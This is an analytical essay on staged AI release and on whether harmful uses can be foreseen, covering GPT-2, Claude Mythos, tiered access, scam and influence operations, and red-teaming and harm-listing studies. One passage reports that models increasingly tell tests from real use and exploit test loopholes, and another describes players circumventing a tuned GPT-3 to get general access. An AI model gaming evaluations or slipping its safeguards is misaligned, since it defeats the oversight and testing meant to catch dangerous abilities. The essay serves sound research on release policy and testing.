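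Forethought prefers speeding up good tools to slowing down bad ones, partly because most people welcome useful tools and resent delays. Speeding up is also easier, since anyone can start building without persuading the rest of the field. Slowing a technology down takes broad agreement, because a single developer who carries on can undermine it. The ability to act alone, which causes the unilateralist's curse, is an advantage when speeding up good tools. But a developer who acts alone can be wrong about which tools are protective, and create a risk that nobody else agreed to.

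Coordination tools are the clearest case. Forethought warns that some of them could help small cliques gain and keep power at everyone else's expense. An assistant that finds terms acceptable to twenty governments could do the same for five generals planning a coup. Forethought hopes negotiation tools will handle private information confidentially, which would also help the generals. With tools for making binding commitments, people could make credible threats, and humanity might bind itself to choices before it is wise enough to make them well.

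### Foresight for everyone, or for those who can pay

Forethought's 2026 design sketches show how hard it is to limit a protective tool to protective uses. Besides the scenario planner described earlier, they include a forecasting service as easy to use as a search engine. If someone asked how good British AI would be in two years, the service would turn the question into several precise ones, estimate the probability of each answer and explain how those answers might differ from what the person had in mind. A third tool would analyse public information about organisations and people. A reader who clicked on a politician's statement would get a report on the politician's likely incentives and what the statement might reveal.

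Forethought calls these tools "double-edged swords". People could use them to make plans that benefit themselves at others' expense. If forecasts keep improving as users spend more on computing, the richest users could also forecast better than everyone else and outmanoeuvre them. Forethought proposes distributing the tools broadly, because it is much harder to manipulate people or profit from what they don't know when many of them have similar analyses. It thinks the tools will probably do more good than harm, but says this judgement is worth revisiting.

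However, Forethought also expects the main early users to be governments, companies and other organisations, because the tools may take a lot of time and computing to use well. Most of the public would benefit indirectly, for example through better journalism. So the broad distribution that makes the tools safer may come last. Restricting early access would make this worse, since whoever the maker trusted first would have better foresight than everyone else. The maker of such a tool might do better to start by offering a weak version to many people than a strong one to a few.

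Even trusted users with good intentions can get bad results from an AI planning tool. A foresight practitioner who commented on Forethought's *AI tools for strategic awareness* said scenario planning is often valuable because it gets the relevant people into a room to think about the future. If they get four options from a computer instead, they may lose the skill of thinking about the future, and people with important unwritten knowledge may never contribute it. A trial that measured only the quality of the scenarios would not detect these losses.

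### What OpenAI learned from GPT-2

The staged release of GPT-2 in 2019 is a good early test of whether a maker can learn enough between stages to justify the wait. The model wrote passable paragraphs from a short prompt. OpenAI feared that people would use it to generate fake news, impersonate others in email and automate abuse on social media, so it first published only the smallest version. In *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019), OpenAI's staff and outside partners explained what happened next.

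| Stage in 2019 | Size of model, in parameters | What OpenAI published with it |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | The announcement of GPT-2 |
| May | 355 million | Sample outputs from all four sizes, for work on detection and bias |
| August | 774 million | A first report and a template agreement for sharing models |
| November | 1.5 billion | An updated report and a program for detecting GPT-2's text |

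OpenAI watched websites and anonymous forums where people had organised disinformation or hate campaigns, and talked to security experts and to defence and intelligence officials. It divided possible attackers into people with little skill, people who could program well enough to build something like a spam tool, and well-funded groups such as state-sponsored hackers. On the forums it found talk of misusing GPT-2 but no sign that anyone was writing code to do it. Solaiman and colleagues attributed the talk to press coverage of the original announcement, and it had declined by mid-May.

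This is decent evidence about amateurs, who tend to discuss their plans in public, but weak evidence about professionals. Solaiman and colleagues said the best-resourced attackers were both the most likely to have the means and motivation for misuse and the hardest to observe. They knew several governments had experimented with GPT-2 and other language models. They expected the staged release to affect mainly attackers with low or moderate skills.

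Outside partners produced some of the most useful results. Terrorism researchers at the Middlebury Institute trained versions of GPT-2 to write propaganda for four ideologies, showing that extremists could do the same. Cornell researchers asked people to rate the credibility of GPT-2's text out of 10. The 355-million-parameter version scored 6.07, the 774-million version 6.72 and the largest 6.91. OpenAI cited the small difference between the last two as a reason to publish the largest, since the version already available was almost as convincing. A finding at one stage of the release therefore informed the next. But the scores don't show how cheaply someone could produce ten thousand convincing articles, which was closer to OpenAI's original worry.

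The time between stages also helped OpenAI find out how poor the available defence was. Its detector recognised about 95% of the largest model's output, which OpenAI judged too low to rely on. In August it had put the accuracy needed in practice at 99.9 to 99.99%. If a forum had a million posts, 10,000 of them written by a machine, and the detector was also wrong about 5% of human posts, it would correctly flag 9,500 machine posts and wrongly flag 49,500 human ones. About five in six flagged posts would therefore be human. With 99.9% accuracy, that share would fall to about one in eleven.

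By August, OpenAI had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. Two master's students at Brown University with no experience of language modelling also built a copy and published it. In *OpenGPT-2*, Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues estimated that training it cost about $50,000 in cloud computing. Their model predicted text about as well as OpenAI's on most of the datasets they tried. They argued that OpenAI's strategy wrongly assumed the model was hard to copy, and that large language models were the best means of detecting machine-written text. OpenAI released its own largest version about three months later.

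Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, planned to publish his copy of GPT-2 but changed his mind after talking with researchers, and the makers of GROVER, a similar model, also released it in stages. But developers knew too little about one another's plans. OpenAI was largely unable to find out how far other groups had got, and the Brown team tried several times without success to reach the original GPT-2 researchers for technical details. By November, larger models were already public. OpenAI completed its release as planned, partly to give other developers a test case of the whole process.

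Opinion about the episode is still divided. MIT Technology Review reported in 2019 that OpenAI considered staged release and research partnerships worth repeating. The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos* reports that the industry scoffed when OpenAI withheld the model, though parts of the research community thought it a wise precaution. Jack Clark, who helped write the 2019 report, reflected on it in a 2024 text quoted by Willison (2024). Clark had become extremely cautious about giving governments power over AI because he thinks they never give power back. He still supported the report's recommendation that governments systematically monitor AI's capabilities and effects on society.

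GPT-2 turned out to be less dangerous than OpenAI feared, so the delay probably prevented little harm. But OpenAI couldn't have known that in February, and the public apparently lost little by waiting nine months for the largest version of a research model. OpenAI also learned that staged release, even of more dangerous models, works only while rivals can't or won't publish an equivalent. For GPT-2, that period lasted about half a year.

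### The two-tier releases of 2026

In 2019, staged release meant publishing weaker models first. The term took on a looser meaning when companies began to offer models only through their own servers. According to *Staged release*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, staged release of a hosted model generally means giving a few people access first, then fixing whatever problems appear. The post argues that this is probably not very useful when each new model is only slightly better than the last, at least until models come close to dangerous capabilities.

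Anthropic thought it had reached that point in April 2026, when it restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview. According to the University of Maryland's *The Deferral Trap*, the company published a 244-page system card describing the model's abilities and risks, and wanted defenders to get ahead before less scrupulous developers had something equivalent. Schneier on Security's *Mythos Sets the World on Edge* (2026) lists Microsoft, Apple, Amazon Web Services and the security company CrowdStrike among the organisations with access. Scientific American's *What is Mythos, Anthropic's unreleased AI model* found that security experts agreed the model's abilities mattered, although some doubted the most alarming claims.

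Two months later Anthropic added safeguards and offered the model to anyone who would pay. In *The revenge of Claude Mythos*, Marcus treats this as a sign that people had panicked over nothing, noting that the world hadn't ended and that Anthropic's valuation had jumped after the warnings. His suspicion about the motive is reasonable, because a company gains prestige by calling its product too dangerous to sell. But only 50 organisations had the model during the wait, so the absence of a disaster is poor evidence that a public release in April would have been safe. A staged release is also supposed to widen access once safeguards exist. To judge whether the wait was worthwhile, outsiders would need to know what Anthropic learned and what defenders repaired during it.

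Anthropic later sold the same model under two names, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, with different safeguards. Under such an arrangement, the help customers get depends on which version they have. A maker can therefore widen access to ordinary uses before the dangerous ones are safe for everybody. It also has to keep users from bypassing the stricter safeguards, since anyone who does gets the abilities those safeguards were meant to restrict.

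OpenAI set up tiers of access for cybersecurity work. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics* (2026) describes its Trusted Access for Cyber programme, in which people verify their identity before doing potentially high-risk security work. Companies have a separate route, and OpenAI invites some researchers and teams who need a more permissive model. It later expanded the programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams responsible for critical software, and offered them a version called GPT-5.4-Cyber. After its August warning about Astra, OpenAI began releasing the model in September with its cyber functions restricted.

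### Who counts as a defender

Both arrangements need someone to decide who is trustworthy, and so far that has been the company selling the model. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics* points out that a closed circle may reduce misuse but also narrows the benefit to defenders and makes it depend on a vendor's private decisions. Outsiders also can't reproduce the results. Large software vendors are a sensible first choice, because one fix by Microsoft protects many customers. But a volunteer who maintains a small piece of software used in thousands of products may protect just as many people and have no contact at Anthropic.

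*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) proposes basing access to the most capable systems on legitimate need, the applicant's responsibility, technical safeguards and the consequences of misuse, rather than on size alone. The provider would check identities, log use and revoke access when necessary, so that it could trace every use to an accountable party. The proposal would also set a ceiling above which nobody should build or deploy a system, whatever the access rules. These criteria are reasonable for a power company or a bank, but they are harder for the four-person fraud charity to meet, because it has a legitimate need but no security department to confirm that its computers are secure.

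Identity checks also verify who people are, but not what they intend to do. A verified security researcher can sell a flaw to criminals, and an attacker can take over an approved account. Logging may deter some of this misuse in cybersecurity, where a request to exploit a particular company's server is suspicious. But the fraud ring's requests look the same as the charity's, so reviewing the logs would not reveal the fraud.

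Buterin would object to letting a company decide at all, because the people in charge are often a source of danger. He gives the example of Covid, when the World Health Organization took years to acknowledge that the virus was airborne. The objection is strongest for Forethought's coordination tools, because the danger is that a powerful few will misuse them. A rule that gives established governments and large companies access first would give those tools to the people best placed to abuse them.

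A neutral body could make some decisions instead of the company. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) proposes that a third party choose who gets early access. Auditors who depend on the company for access may worry about losing it if they publish unflattering findings, and a neutral body would reduce that worry. It could also reserve places for small organisations. But it would still have to tell protective purposes from harmful ones, and nobody has explained how to do that reliably for a tool that mainly summarises and plans.

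### What defenders can do with a head start

A head start helps defenders most when they can repair every flaw before attackers get the same model. Once a vendor repairs a flaw, it is gone for everyone who installs the repair. Suppose a new model finds 1,000 serious flaws at once and vendors repair 150 a month. If attackers get the model after two months, 700 flaws are left for them to find. If vendors could repair 500 a month, none would be left. Since repair was the bottleneck for Mythos, doubling the number of people who repair flaws might have helped as much as doubling the wait.

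Many defences against the misuse of thinking tools are never finished. A bank that trains its staff to recognise fraudulent calls has to train new staff next year, and a teacher has to judge every essay separately. In these cases early access gives defenders practice and better methods, but not lasting fixes. OpenAI's work on detecting GPT-2 output is a modest example. OpenAI found that training a detector on the output of larger models made it more accurate and robust, so early access to an unreleased model did help. But the larger models' output was also harder to detect, and publishing the detector let adversaries learn how to evade it.

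Some harms also take much less time to cause than to protect against. The biology assistant might help a beginner make a virus within months, while a laboratory with the same assistant might need years to develop a vaccine and get it approved. Two months of exclusive access for the laboratory would do little to close that gap. A network for detecting viruses in sewage could be ready sooner, but someone has to pay for it and install it. A maker who justifies a delay by saying it gives defenders time should therefore name the defence and say how long it takes to put in place.

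### What a small trial can reveal

Even a well-chosen first group may be too small to show what the public will do. Suppose one user in 10,000 would find a particular harmful use. If every user has the same independent chance of finding it, a trial reveals it with probability

1 − 0.9999ⁿ

where n is the number of users.

| Users with access | Chance that at least one finds the harmful use |
|---|---|
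| 100 | 1% |
| 1,000 | 10% |
| 10,000 | 63% |
| 100,000 | Over 99.9% |

With ten million users, about a thousand people would find it. The calculation overstates what the trial would reveal, because makers choose early users for being trustworthy. Fifty security-minded organisations will discover a lot about software flaws but very little about how a lonely teenager or a fraud ring uses the model. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* concedes that a staged release may not reveal every use, and gives this as another reason to let a third party choose the first users. The third party's board could deliberately choose people unlike the company's usual partners.

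The early stages of GPT-2's release revealed good uses much better than bad ones. Within months outsiders had built a writing aid, a text adventure game and a program that completes computer code. People publish tools like these, but criminals rarely publicize their work, and OpenAI couldn't see what anyone did with a downloaded model. A hosted service removes part of this problem because the company can study users' requests. But OpenAI still found misuse of GPT-3, GPT-2's successor, after releasing it.

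The public can also be more capable than the trial group because other people may build tools that make the model easier to use. Solaiman and colleagues expected websites that let anyone type a prompt into GPT-2 to widen the range of users. They compared the danger to LOIC, a program that let unskilled people flood a website with traffic. A trial that ends before such an interface exists misses the users it would bring in. Makers also have no standard length for a trial. Solaiman observed in 2023 that substantial research on social effects takes at least several weeks and sometimes years.

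A sensible response is to make each stage several times larger than the last and to keep the power to revoke access. In the example, the company would probably notice the harmful use when it had 10,000 to 100,000 users instead of ten million, provided the use left a recognisable trace. Catching it then would prevent most of the damage from phishing or unfair screening of job applicants. But early detection would help little if the first person to find the use could start an epidemic with it. For harms on that scale, the company needs evidence from tests before it gives any outsider access.

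## Can harmful uses be foreseen before release?

A maker who delays release for testing is relying on someone to foresee how people might misuse the tool. Scholars doubted this kind of foresight long before chat assistants existed. In his 1936 essay *The Unanticipated Consequences of Purposive Social Action*, the American sociologist Robert Merton asked why planned actions so often have unexpected results. Some people don't know enough, and finding out would take more time and effort than they can spare. Others assume that what worked last time will work again. Some want the immediate result so badly that they don't consider other effects, and some feel that their values require the act whatever the consequences. A public prediction can also change people's behaviour and so prevent what it predicted.

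These causes need different remedies. Another year of research may help a company that lacks knowledge, but not one so eager to launch that nobody asks about misuse. Merton also pointed out that an unforeseen result need not be bad.

The British scholar David Collingridge described a problem of timing in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). People can control a new technology fairly easily, but they know too little about its harms to justify doing so. By the time the harms are obvious, so much depends on the technology that controlling it is slow and expensive. Collingridge recalled that a British royal commission in the early days of the motor car thought the car's most serious problem was dust from untarred roads. He wanted decision-makers to prefer choices they could easily correct later, because he didn't expect better forecasting to solve the problem. The maker of an AI model loses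 most control over it on the day they publish its weights, whereas roads and suburbs took decades to grow up around the car.

Neither book nor essay shows how often predictions about AI go wrong. For that, one has to compare what people expected with what happened.

### A forecast from 2018

In February 2017, experts on AI, drones, cybersecurity and terrorism met in Oxford to discuss how people might use AI to do harm. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin et al., 2018), the resulting report, covered technologies that already existed or seemed plausible within five years. ChatGPT was more than four years away, so the experts had to reason from general properties of AI systems. A trained system can do some tasks faster or more cheaply than a person, and with more computing power it can do many more of them. The participants therefore expected more people to be able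 to carry out familiar attacks, more often and against more targets, and expected some new kinds of attack to appear.

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) described two scams, both very likely run from Cambodia. The company had closed the ChatGPT accounts used in them. One, which OpenAI called "Date Bait", lured Indonesian men to a fake dating service. In the other, "False Witness", criminals posed as lawyers who could recover money people had lost to fraud. Several details closely match the 2018 report.

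| Described in 2018 | Found in the two scams |
|---|---|
| Attackers who don't speak their victims' language | "False Witness" used ChatGPT mostly to translate messages to and from victims |
| Chatbots that win people's trust in long conversations | "Date Bait" advertisements led to a chatbot posing as a flirtatious receptionist |
| Software that estimates a victim's wealth and willingness to pay | "Date Bait" had ChatGPT write daily reports with the sum the scammers hoped to take from each victim |

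The 2018 report also described attackers who try to copy a company's model by sending it many inputs and studying the outputs. OpenAI's *Security* news page lists a similar case from September 2026, a distillation campaign, in which people train one model on the outputs of another.

This is a good record, but the forecast was so broad that some of it was almost certain to come true. Brundage and colleagues didn't offer their scenarios as firm predictions, and they added that people would undoubtedly invent other malicious uses. In one scenario, an assassin hides a bomb in an office cleaning robot, which approaches a finance minister and explodes. OpenAI couldn't report whether anyone has tried this, because it mainly sees what people do with its own models.

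The 2018 report was less accurate about how much AI would help attackers, predicting that highly effective attacks would become more typical. OpenAI found that some AI-written posts received tens of thousands of views while others from the same batch received almost none, probably because some of the accounts posting them were more popular. Paid advertisements apparently mattered a good deal in the dating scam. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) also describes criminals who used AI to make their existing methods more efficient but did not build new ones around it. *Generative AI Misuse* (2024) found that most of the reported cases it studied took little technical skill.

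Much of the help the scammers wanted was with office work. The people behind "Date Bait" asked ChatGPT to analyse their accounts and to translate between Chinese-speaking supervisors and Indonesian-speaking staff. A few users identified themselves as scam workers, for example by giving "scammer" as their occupation when they asked for tax advice. The 2018 report had mentioned some routine tasks in cybercrime, such as processing payments, but a company that read it that year would have looked for personalised phishing emails long before staff reports.

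A user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help plan a covert campaign against Japan's prime minister. ChatGPT refused, but it did edit the user's progress reports on similar campaigns. Those reports suggested that the campaign against the prime minister had gone ahead without ChatGPT's help. OpenAI had foreseen the request for a plan well enough for the model to refuse it, but a request to edit a progress report is much harder to recognise as part of the same project.

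A maker can foresee a harmful use more easily after seeing one example of it. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) exposed a supposed expert institute in Israel with copied academic work and a "sovereignty" index that favoured Russia. Two months later, the company reported another Russian front, a research centre on the Indian diaspora in Latin America. *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) reports that the centre recruited local people who apparently didn't know whom they were working for and did honest research. After August, anyone could have predicted more fake institutes, but this one would still have been hard to identify from its staff's work because much of what it published was real.

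### What OpenAI expected of GPT-3 and ChatGPT

In June 2020, OpenAI began giving outside developers access to GPT-3, a language model it hosted on its own servers. It worried most about influence operations (organised efforts to mislead the public) and designed its rules and monitoring around dangers such as misleading political text. *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022), published almost two years later, compares these fears with the misuse OpenAI found. The company had stopped hundreds of people from misusing GPT-3, for a much wider range of purposes than it had focused on. It hadn't anticipated some of these uses and had expected others to be rarer. Examples include spam for dubious medical products and role-play of racist fantasies.

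OpenAI limited the length of the text that GPT-3 could produce because past influence operations had employed people to write long misleading articles. A pilot study then found that the limit had little effect on how often users broke the rules. The company came to think that short posts, which make misleading material look popular, might be the greater danger. It had been right to worry about influence operations, but it expected new ones to resemble those of the past. This is an example of Merton's second cause, the assumption that what happened before will happen again.

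The 2022 account is an imperfect test of OpenAI's foresight because the company wrote it about itself, gave no figures for each kind of misuse, and could count only what it detected. If would-be propagandists stayed away because OpenAI was watching for them, its warning partly prevented the misuse the company had predicted, as in Merton's last cause. A shortage of propaganda on GPT-3 therefore doesn't prove that the original fear was foolish.

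Even the ordinary uses of ChatGPT were a surprise. OpenAI launched it in November 2022 as a research preview, with sample conversations that included help debugging code. By 2025 about a tenth of the world's adults were using it. In *How People Use ChatGPT*, Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025) sorted a representative sample of conversations by topic, using an automated system that protected users' privacy. Nearly 80% of the conversations were about practical guidance, information or writing. Programming and self-expression each made up a fairly small share. The Fuqua School of Business' *How Do 700 Million People Use ChatGPT?* remarks that few people would have predicted that ChatGPT would become such a part of everyday routines.

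People can use similar models from different companies for different things. Anthropic reported in September 2025 that computing and mathematical tasks, mostly coding, made up over a third of the use of its assistant, Claude. What people do with a tool therefore depends partly on its customers, its price and how it looks on the screen, and a maker can't learn much about these from testing the model alone.

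We can learn little about harm from usage studies of this kind. A system that sorts messages by topic would put a fraud ring's request for studies under information and its telephone script under writing, along with the charity's leaflet. Rare uses can also matter a great deal because the total number of messages is so large. People send ChatGPT over 18 billion messages a week, according to the Fuqua School, so a use that makes up one message in a million still accounts for over 18,000 a week. A sample of 1.5 million conversations, the number OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT* gives for the study, would contain only one or two examples if such a use were equally rare among conversations.

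### How a model can surprise its own maker

Developers can predict very accurately how much better a model will get at predicting text when they train it with more data and computing power, because the improvement follows a smooth curve. But Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues (2022), in *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models*, point out that this curve doesn't show which particular abilities the model will have. They compare this to forecasting the weather, where anyone can predict that summer will be warmer than winter without knowing whether it will rain next Tuesday.

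GPT-3's ability to add two three-digit numbers appeared abruptly as the model grew. Versions with fewer than 6 billion parameters gave the right answer less than 1% of the time. The version with 13 billion was right 8% of the time, and the one with 175 billion was right 80% of the time. If a dangerous ability appeared as abruptly, tests on smaller models would give almost no warning of it.

Some of this abruptness comes from the scoring. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that many sudden jumps become gradual when researchers give credit for partly correct answers. If a model gets each digit of a three-digit answer right with probability *p*, independently of the others, it gets the whole answer right with probability *p*³. A model that gets 20% of the digits right then gets 0.8% of the answers right, one at 43% gets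 8%, and one at 93% gets 80%. Anyone counting correct digits would have seen the ability developing before most whole answers were right. This is encouraging for makers who know what to measure, but for a user who needs every step of a project to work, the improvement is still sudden.

Nobody can measure a model's performance on a task that nobody has thought of. Ganguli and colleagues write that a model's makers and users may be unaware of most of what it can do, because some abilities stay hidden until someone happens to type the right request. The text adventure game AI Dungeon ran on a version of GPT-3 that its developers had tuned for fantasy stories. The tuning did not remove the model's other abilities, and players found inputs that got it to discuss anything, which gave them general access to GPT-3.

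Ganguli and colleagues also tested language models on a task the models were not designed for, predicting from a short description whether a criminal defendant would offend again. The researchers strongly oppose using models for this, but chose it as a flagrant example of how a harmful ability can develop unnoticed in a model trained only to continue text.

*The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) predicts that some misuse will be evident from an assistant's own capabilities, but that much more will result from how people connect it to other systems. For instance, a drafting aid that can also read a customer list and send email is far more useful to a fraud ring than one that only drafts. If someone else adds those connections after release, the maker will not have tested the tool that the ring uses.

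### Improvements that arrive after release

People also find ways to get better results from an existing model. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain et al., 2023) describes five types of "post-training enhancement", or techniques applied after a model's initial training. Developers can use these techniques before release, but other people can also use them afterwards, which makes the gain a post-deployment enhancement. The five types are giving the model a tool such as a web browser, writing better prompts, writing software that guides it through a task, having it produce many answers and selecting the best, and using it to generate data for further training.

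Davidson and colleagues compared these different methods by estimating how much more computing power a developer would have needed in training to get the same improvement. On the relevant tests, most of the methods they reviewed matched the gain from a more than fivefold increase in training computing power, and some matched the gain from a more than twentyfold increase. Fine-tuning, which means training a finished model a little further, typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training.

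Suppose a company spends $100 million training a model, and its tests show that the model falls slightly short of a dangerous ability. If costs rise in line with computing power, training a better model might have cost over $500 million. But an outsider with a good idea might get the same improvement on that task for under $1 million. The company should therefore test the model with the best enhancements it can find and leave a margin for better ones.

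It is hard to say how large this margin should be. Davidson and colleagues relied on published results and ran no experiments of their own, and a method that helps a lot with mathematics may do nothing for biology. Gains from several methods also don't simply multiply. Such methods have become more important since 2023. Bengio and colleagues write that improvements increasingly come from techniques developers apply after a model's initial training. Gains have been especially large on complex reasoning tasks when a model can use more computing power to work through intermediate steps before it answers.

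Ordinary users found an early form of this last method in 2020. People playing with GPT-3, some of them through AI Dungeon, noticed that it did better at arithmetic if they had it explain its working step by step. They needed no access to the weights and no training in computer science. Google researchers described the technique systematically in January 2022 as "chain-of-thought prompting". Later that year, Kojima and colleagues reported in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* that adding the sentence "Let's think step by step" to a set of arithmetic problems raised the share an OpenAI model solved from 17.7% to 78.7%. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model it had trained to reason at length before answering.

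OpenAI could have tested GPT-3's arithmetic very carefully in 2020 and still underestimated it. The model had a capability overhang, meaning ability that ordinary testing would miss, and a one-sentence prompt to reason step by step was enough to reveal much of it. Testers now routinely use step-by-step reasoning, so they will not overlook this technique again, but the next one may be just as simple. A company that hosts its model can at least watch for new techniques and retest the model when users find one.

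### A danger that experts had not considered

The makers of one drug-discovery tool missed a dangerous use of it, although they had all the knowledge they needed to foresee it. Urbina, Lentzos and colleagues described the episode in *Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery* (2022). Scientists at Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small American company, used AI to search for new medicines. They had never seriously considered how others might misuse their methods until a Swiss conference on chemical and biological weapons invited them to speak on the subject. As an exercise, they then checked whether their software could also propose poisons, and in under six hours it listed about 40,000 candidate compounds, including known nerve agents.

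The scientists made none of these compounds, and identifying a toxic compound is far from producing a weapon. But they were alarmed by how naive they had been. They had worked for years to keep toxic substances out of medicines and understood toxicity better than almost anyone, yet they had failed to imagine that somebody might want it. The closest of Merton's causes is wanting the immediate result, since the scientists were concentrating on finding drugs.

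In this case, the remedy took only a single question from outsiders. This suggests that makers could foresee a fair number of dangerous uses by setting aside a few days to ask about them. It helps to ask people who think about weapons or fraud for a living, because they start from what a criminal wants. But the exercise worked quickly because the tool did one narrow job. Asking the same question about a tool that searches, summarises and plans would produce hundreds of answers, most of them trivial.

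### Testing a model

In red-teaming, testers deliberately try to get harmful results from a model so that its maker can fix the weaknesses before release. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) describes nearly 39,000 such attempts on Anthropic's models. The harmful outputs ranged from offensive language to subtler unethical advice. The main advantage of red-teaming over a fixed set of questions is that testers who may try anything can find a kind of harm that the maker never listed.

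The results are harder to interpret when the testers find nothing. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) calls it naive to conclude from the testers' failure alone that outsiders will also fail to cause harm, because someone with a bad purpose may try much harder than the testers did. Red team members also tend to know what a language model is. The scam workers in Cambodia had different skills, including years of practice in getting money out of strangers.

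A capability evaluation tests what a model can do, such as find flaws in software or troubleshoot a laboratory experiment. The evaluator has to suspect that an ability is dangerous, but doesn't have to foresee who will use it or for what. Google DeepMind runs these evaluations on models without their safeguards, and adds protection only if it finds a dangerous ability. Uplift trials also require someone to name a task in advance.

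Choosing the right tests is difficult. In 2022 OpenAI found that existing academic tests often failed to reflect the misuse it saw in practice. Some covered a single problem, such as gender bias about occupations, and others grouped all problems together as "toxicity". Many used multiple-choice questions, although users mostly ask a model to write something.

Bengio and colleagues report that reliable testing before release has become harder. Models increasingly distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in the tests, so testers could miss a dangerous ability. The GPT-2 and GPT-3 testers mainly had to worry about failing to imagine a harmful use, but testers now also have to ask whether a model would behave the same way with an ordinary user.

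### Making lists of harms

A small toolmaker who can't afford a red team can still write down what might go wrong. Developers who publish models on Hugging Face, the largest site for sharing them, are supposed to do this in a model card, a short document about the model's uses and limits. For *The AI Model Risk Catalog*, Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues (2025) collected 461,181 of these cards in July 2024. Only 64,116 had a section about risks, and about 85% of those sections contained nothing substantive, usually because the developer had left the template unchanged. Only 9,668 cards, about 2% of the total, had real information about risk.

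Most of these developers therefore recorded no attempt to foresee risks, so there is no way to tell how well they would have done. Rao and colleagues assessed those who did try by comparing their lists with 967 risks from the research literature and 869 incidents from a public database of harms. Developers mostly listed technical faults such as bias and unreliable answers. These categories made up over half of the incidents, so the developers were often right about their own models. Researchers wrote more about governance, effects on society and loss of human control, which together made up fewer than 15% of the incidents. Both groups gave too little attention to malicious use and misinformation, which made up the largest share of the incidents. Rao and colleagues think this is because these harms depend on unpredictable human behaviour.

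The database draws on news reports, and journalists prefer a striking fraud to a slow change in who holds power. Its incidents are also a poor guide to catastrophes that haven't happened. Still, the result is a problem for makers of thinking tools, because developers seem worst at foreseeing harm from people who deliberately misuse a product that works as intended.

Some methods for listing harms leave out misuse. *AI Mismatches* (2025) gives design teams charts that compare how well a model would have to perform with how well it realistically can. The charts help teams drop ideas that need more accuracy than AI can offer. They exclude harm from misuse by design, so a team could complete every chart for a literature assistant without discussing fraud.

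The public can also help foresee harmful uses. *Particip-AI* (2024) asked people to imagine uses for AI and what might go wrong with them. When participants considered misuse and unintended effects, 35.3% of their answers concerned social and psychological harm and 32.5% economic harm. When they considered an AI system that worked badly, economic harm was the most common answer, at 33.6%. Ordinary people can evidently think of social effects that a developer would leave out. However, their answers are broad, and nobody yet knows how many will prove correct.

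*RiskLens* (2026) describes several newer tools that use AI to suggest harms. AHA! generates examples of how a system's failures could hurt different people, and ExploreGen proposes possible uses and sorts them by the risk categories of the EU AI Act. BLIP collects bad experiences with earlier technologies from online articles. *RiskLens* itself ranks past incidents by how relevant they are to a new product, based on the product's technical features, how it operates and what users see. The maker of a scenario planner could use it to learn that people had misused a similar product, even if the descriptions of the two had little text in common.

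Farsight, another of these tools, shows developers news of related incidents while they write instructions for a model, and suggests uses, affected people and harms. In *Farsight* (2024), researchers first asked participants to list the possible harms of an email summariser without help. Participants then used Farsight, a simpler version of it or a written guide to consider a program that detects toxic comments, before listing the harms of an article summariser on their own. Many had started with general worries about the AI feature but now considered particular uses and people. Some deliberately considered misuse, or harms that occur even when the product works perfectly, such as a student cheating on homework.

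This result is promising because the participants kept the new habit after they stopped using the tool. But the study measured how they thought, not whether their predictions came true, and a more specific prediction can still be wrong. To test foresight, researchers would have to seal the lists of predictions before release and compare them with what users did over the next few years.

Company filings offer the closest thing to such a test. American law requires listed companies to tell investors about important risks, and they can be held liable for misleading statements. Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Risks Count?*, matched 1,901 AI incidents with the companies' filings before and after each one. They sorted the harms into 24 types and checked whether the company had already disclosed the relevant type.

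| How Allmendinger and colleagues classified the incident | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Company disclosed the type of risk before and after | 845 | 44.5% |
| Only after | 99 | 5.2% |
| Only before | 7 | 0.4% |
| Never | 950 | 50.0% |

Alphabet, Google's parent company, had already disclosed the relevant type of risk when its Gemini chatbot told a student to die. It had not done so when changes to Google's search cut traffic to independent Turkish news sites by 60 to 80%. Across all the incidents, companies disclosed the relevant type of risk for 67% of failures and attacks on their systems, but for only 2% of cases of damage to democracy, the distribution of power or the information people rely on.

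Companies may well have foreseen more than they disclosed, since the law requires them to disclose only risks that matter to investors. They may also have foreseen less than the figures suggest, because almost half of the valid matches depend on a general sentence about the company's AI as a whole, which a lawyer could have written without thinking about any particular harm. The study is therefore better evidence of what companies publish than of what they know. It is a preprint, and language models did most of the sorting, though their results agreed well with those of human coders.

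### Foreseeing the harm and foreseeing the route

When Allmendinger and colleagues repeated the comparison with seven types of harm instead of 24, companies had missed 42% of the incidents instead of half. When companies got credit for disclosing any harm from AI, they had missed only 26%. So whether people can foresee harmful uses depends heavily on how specific they have to be. Almost anyone could have predicted in 2018 that criminals would use language models for fraud, but it would have been close to impossible to predict a fake dating agency with an AI receptionist and a daily report on each victim.

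A company needs to know how people will misuse its tool to design a safeguard that blocks particular requests. OpenAI's limit on the length of GPT-3's output failed because it was aimed at long articles, but the company could change the setting on its own servers. Bengio and colleagues describe the wider problem as an "evidence dilemma", in which acting early can entrench measures that don't work and waiting for conclusive evidence can leave society exposed. A safeguard that is easy to add and that the maker can remove is a sensible way to reduce the risk of entrenchment.

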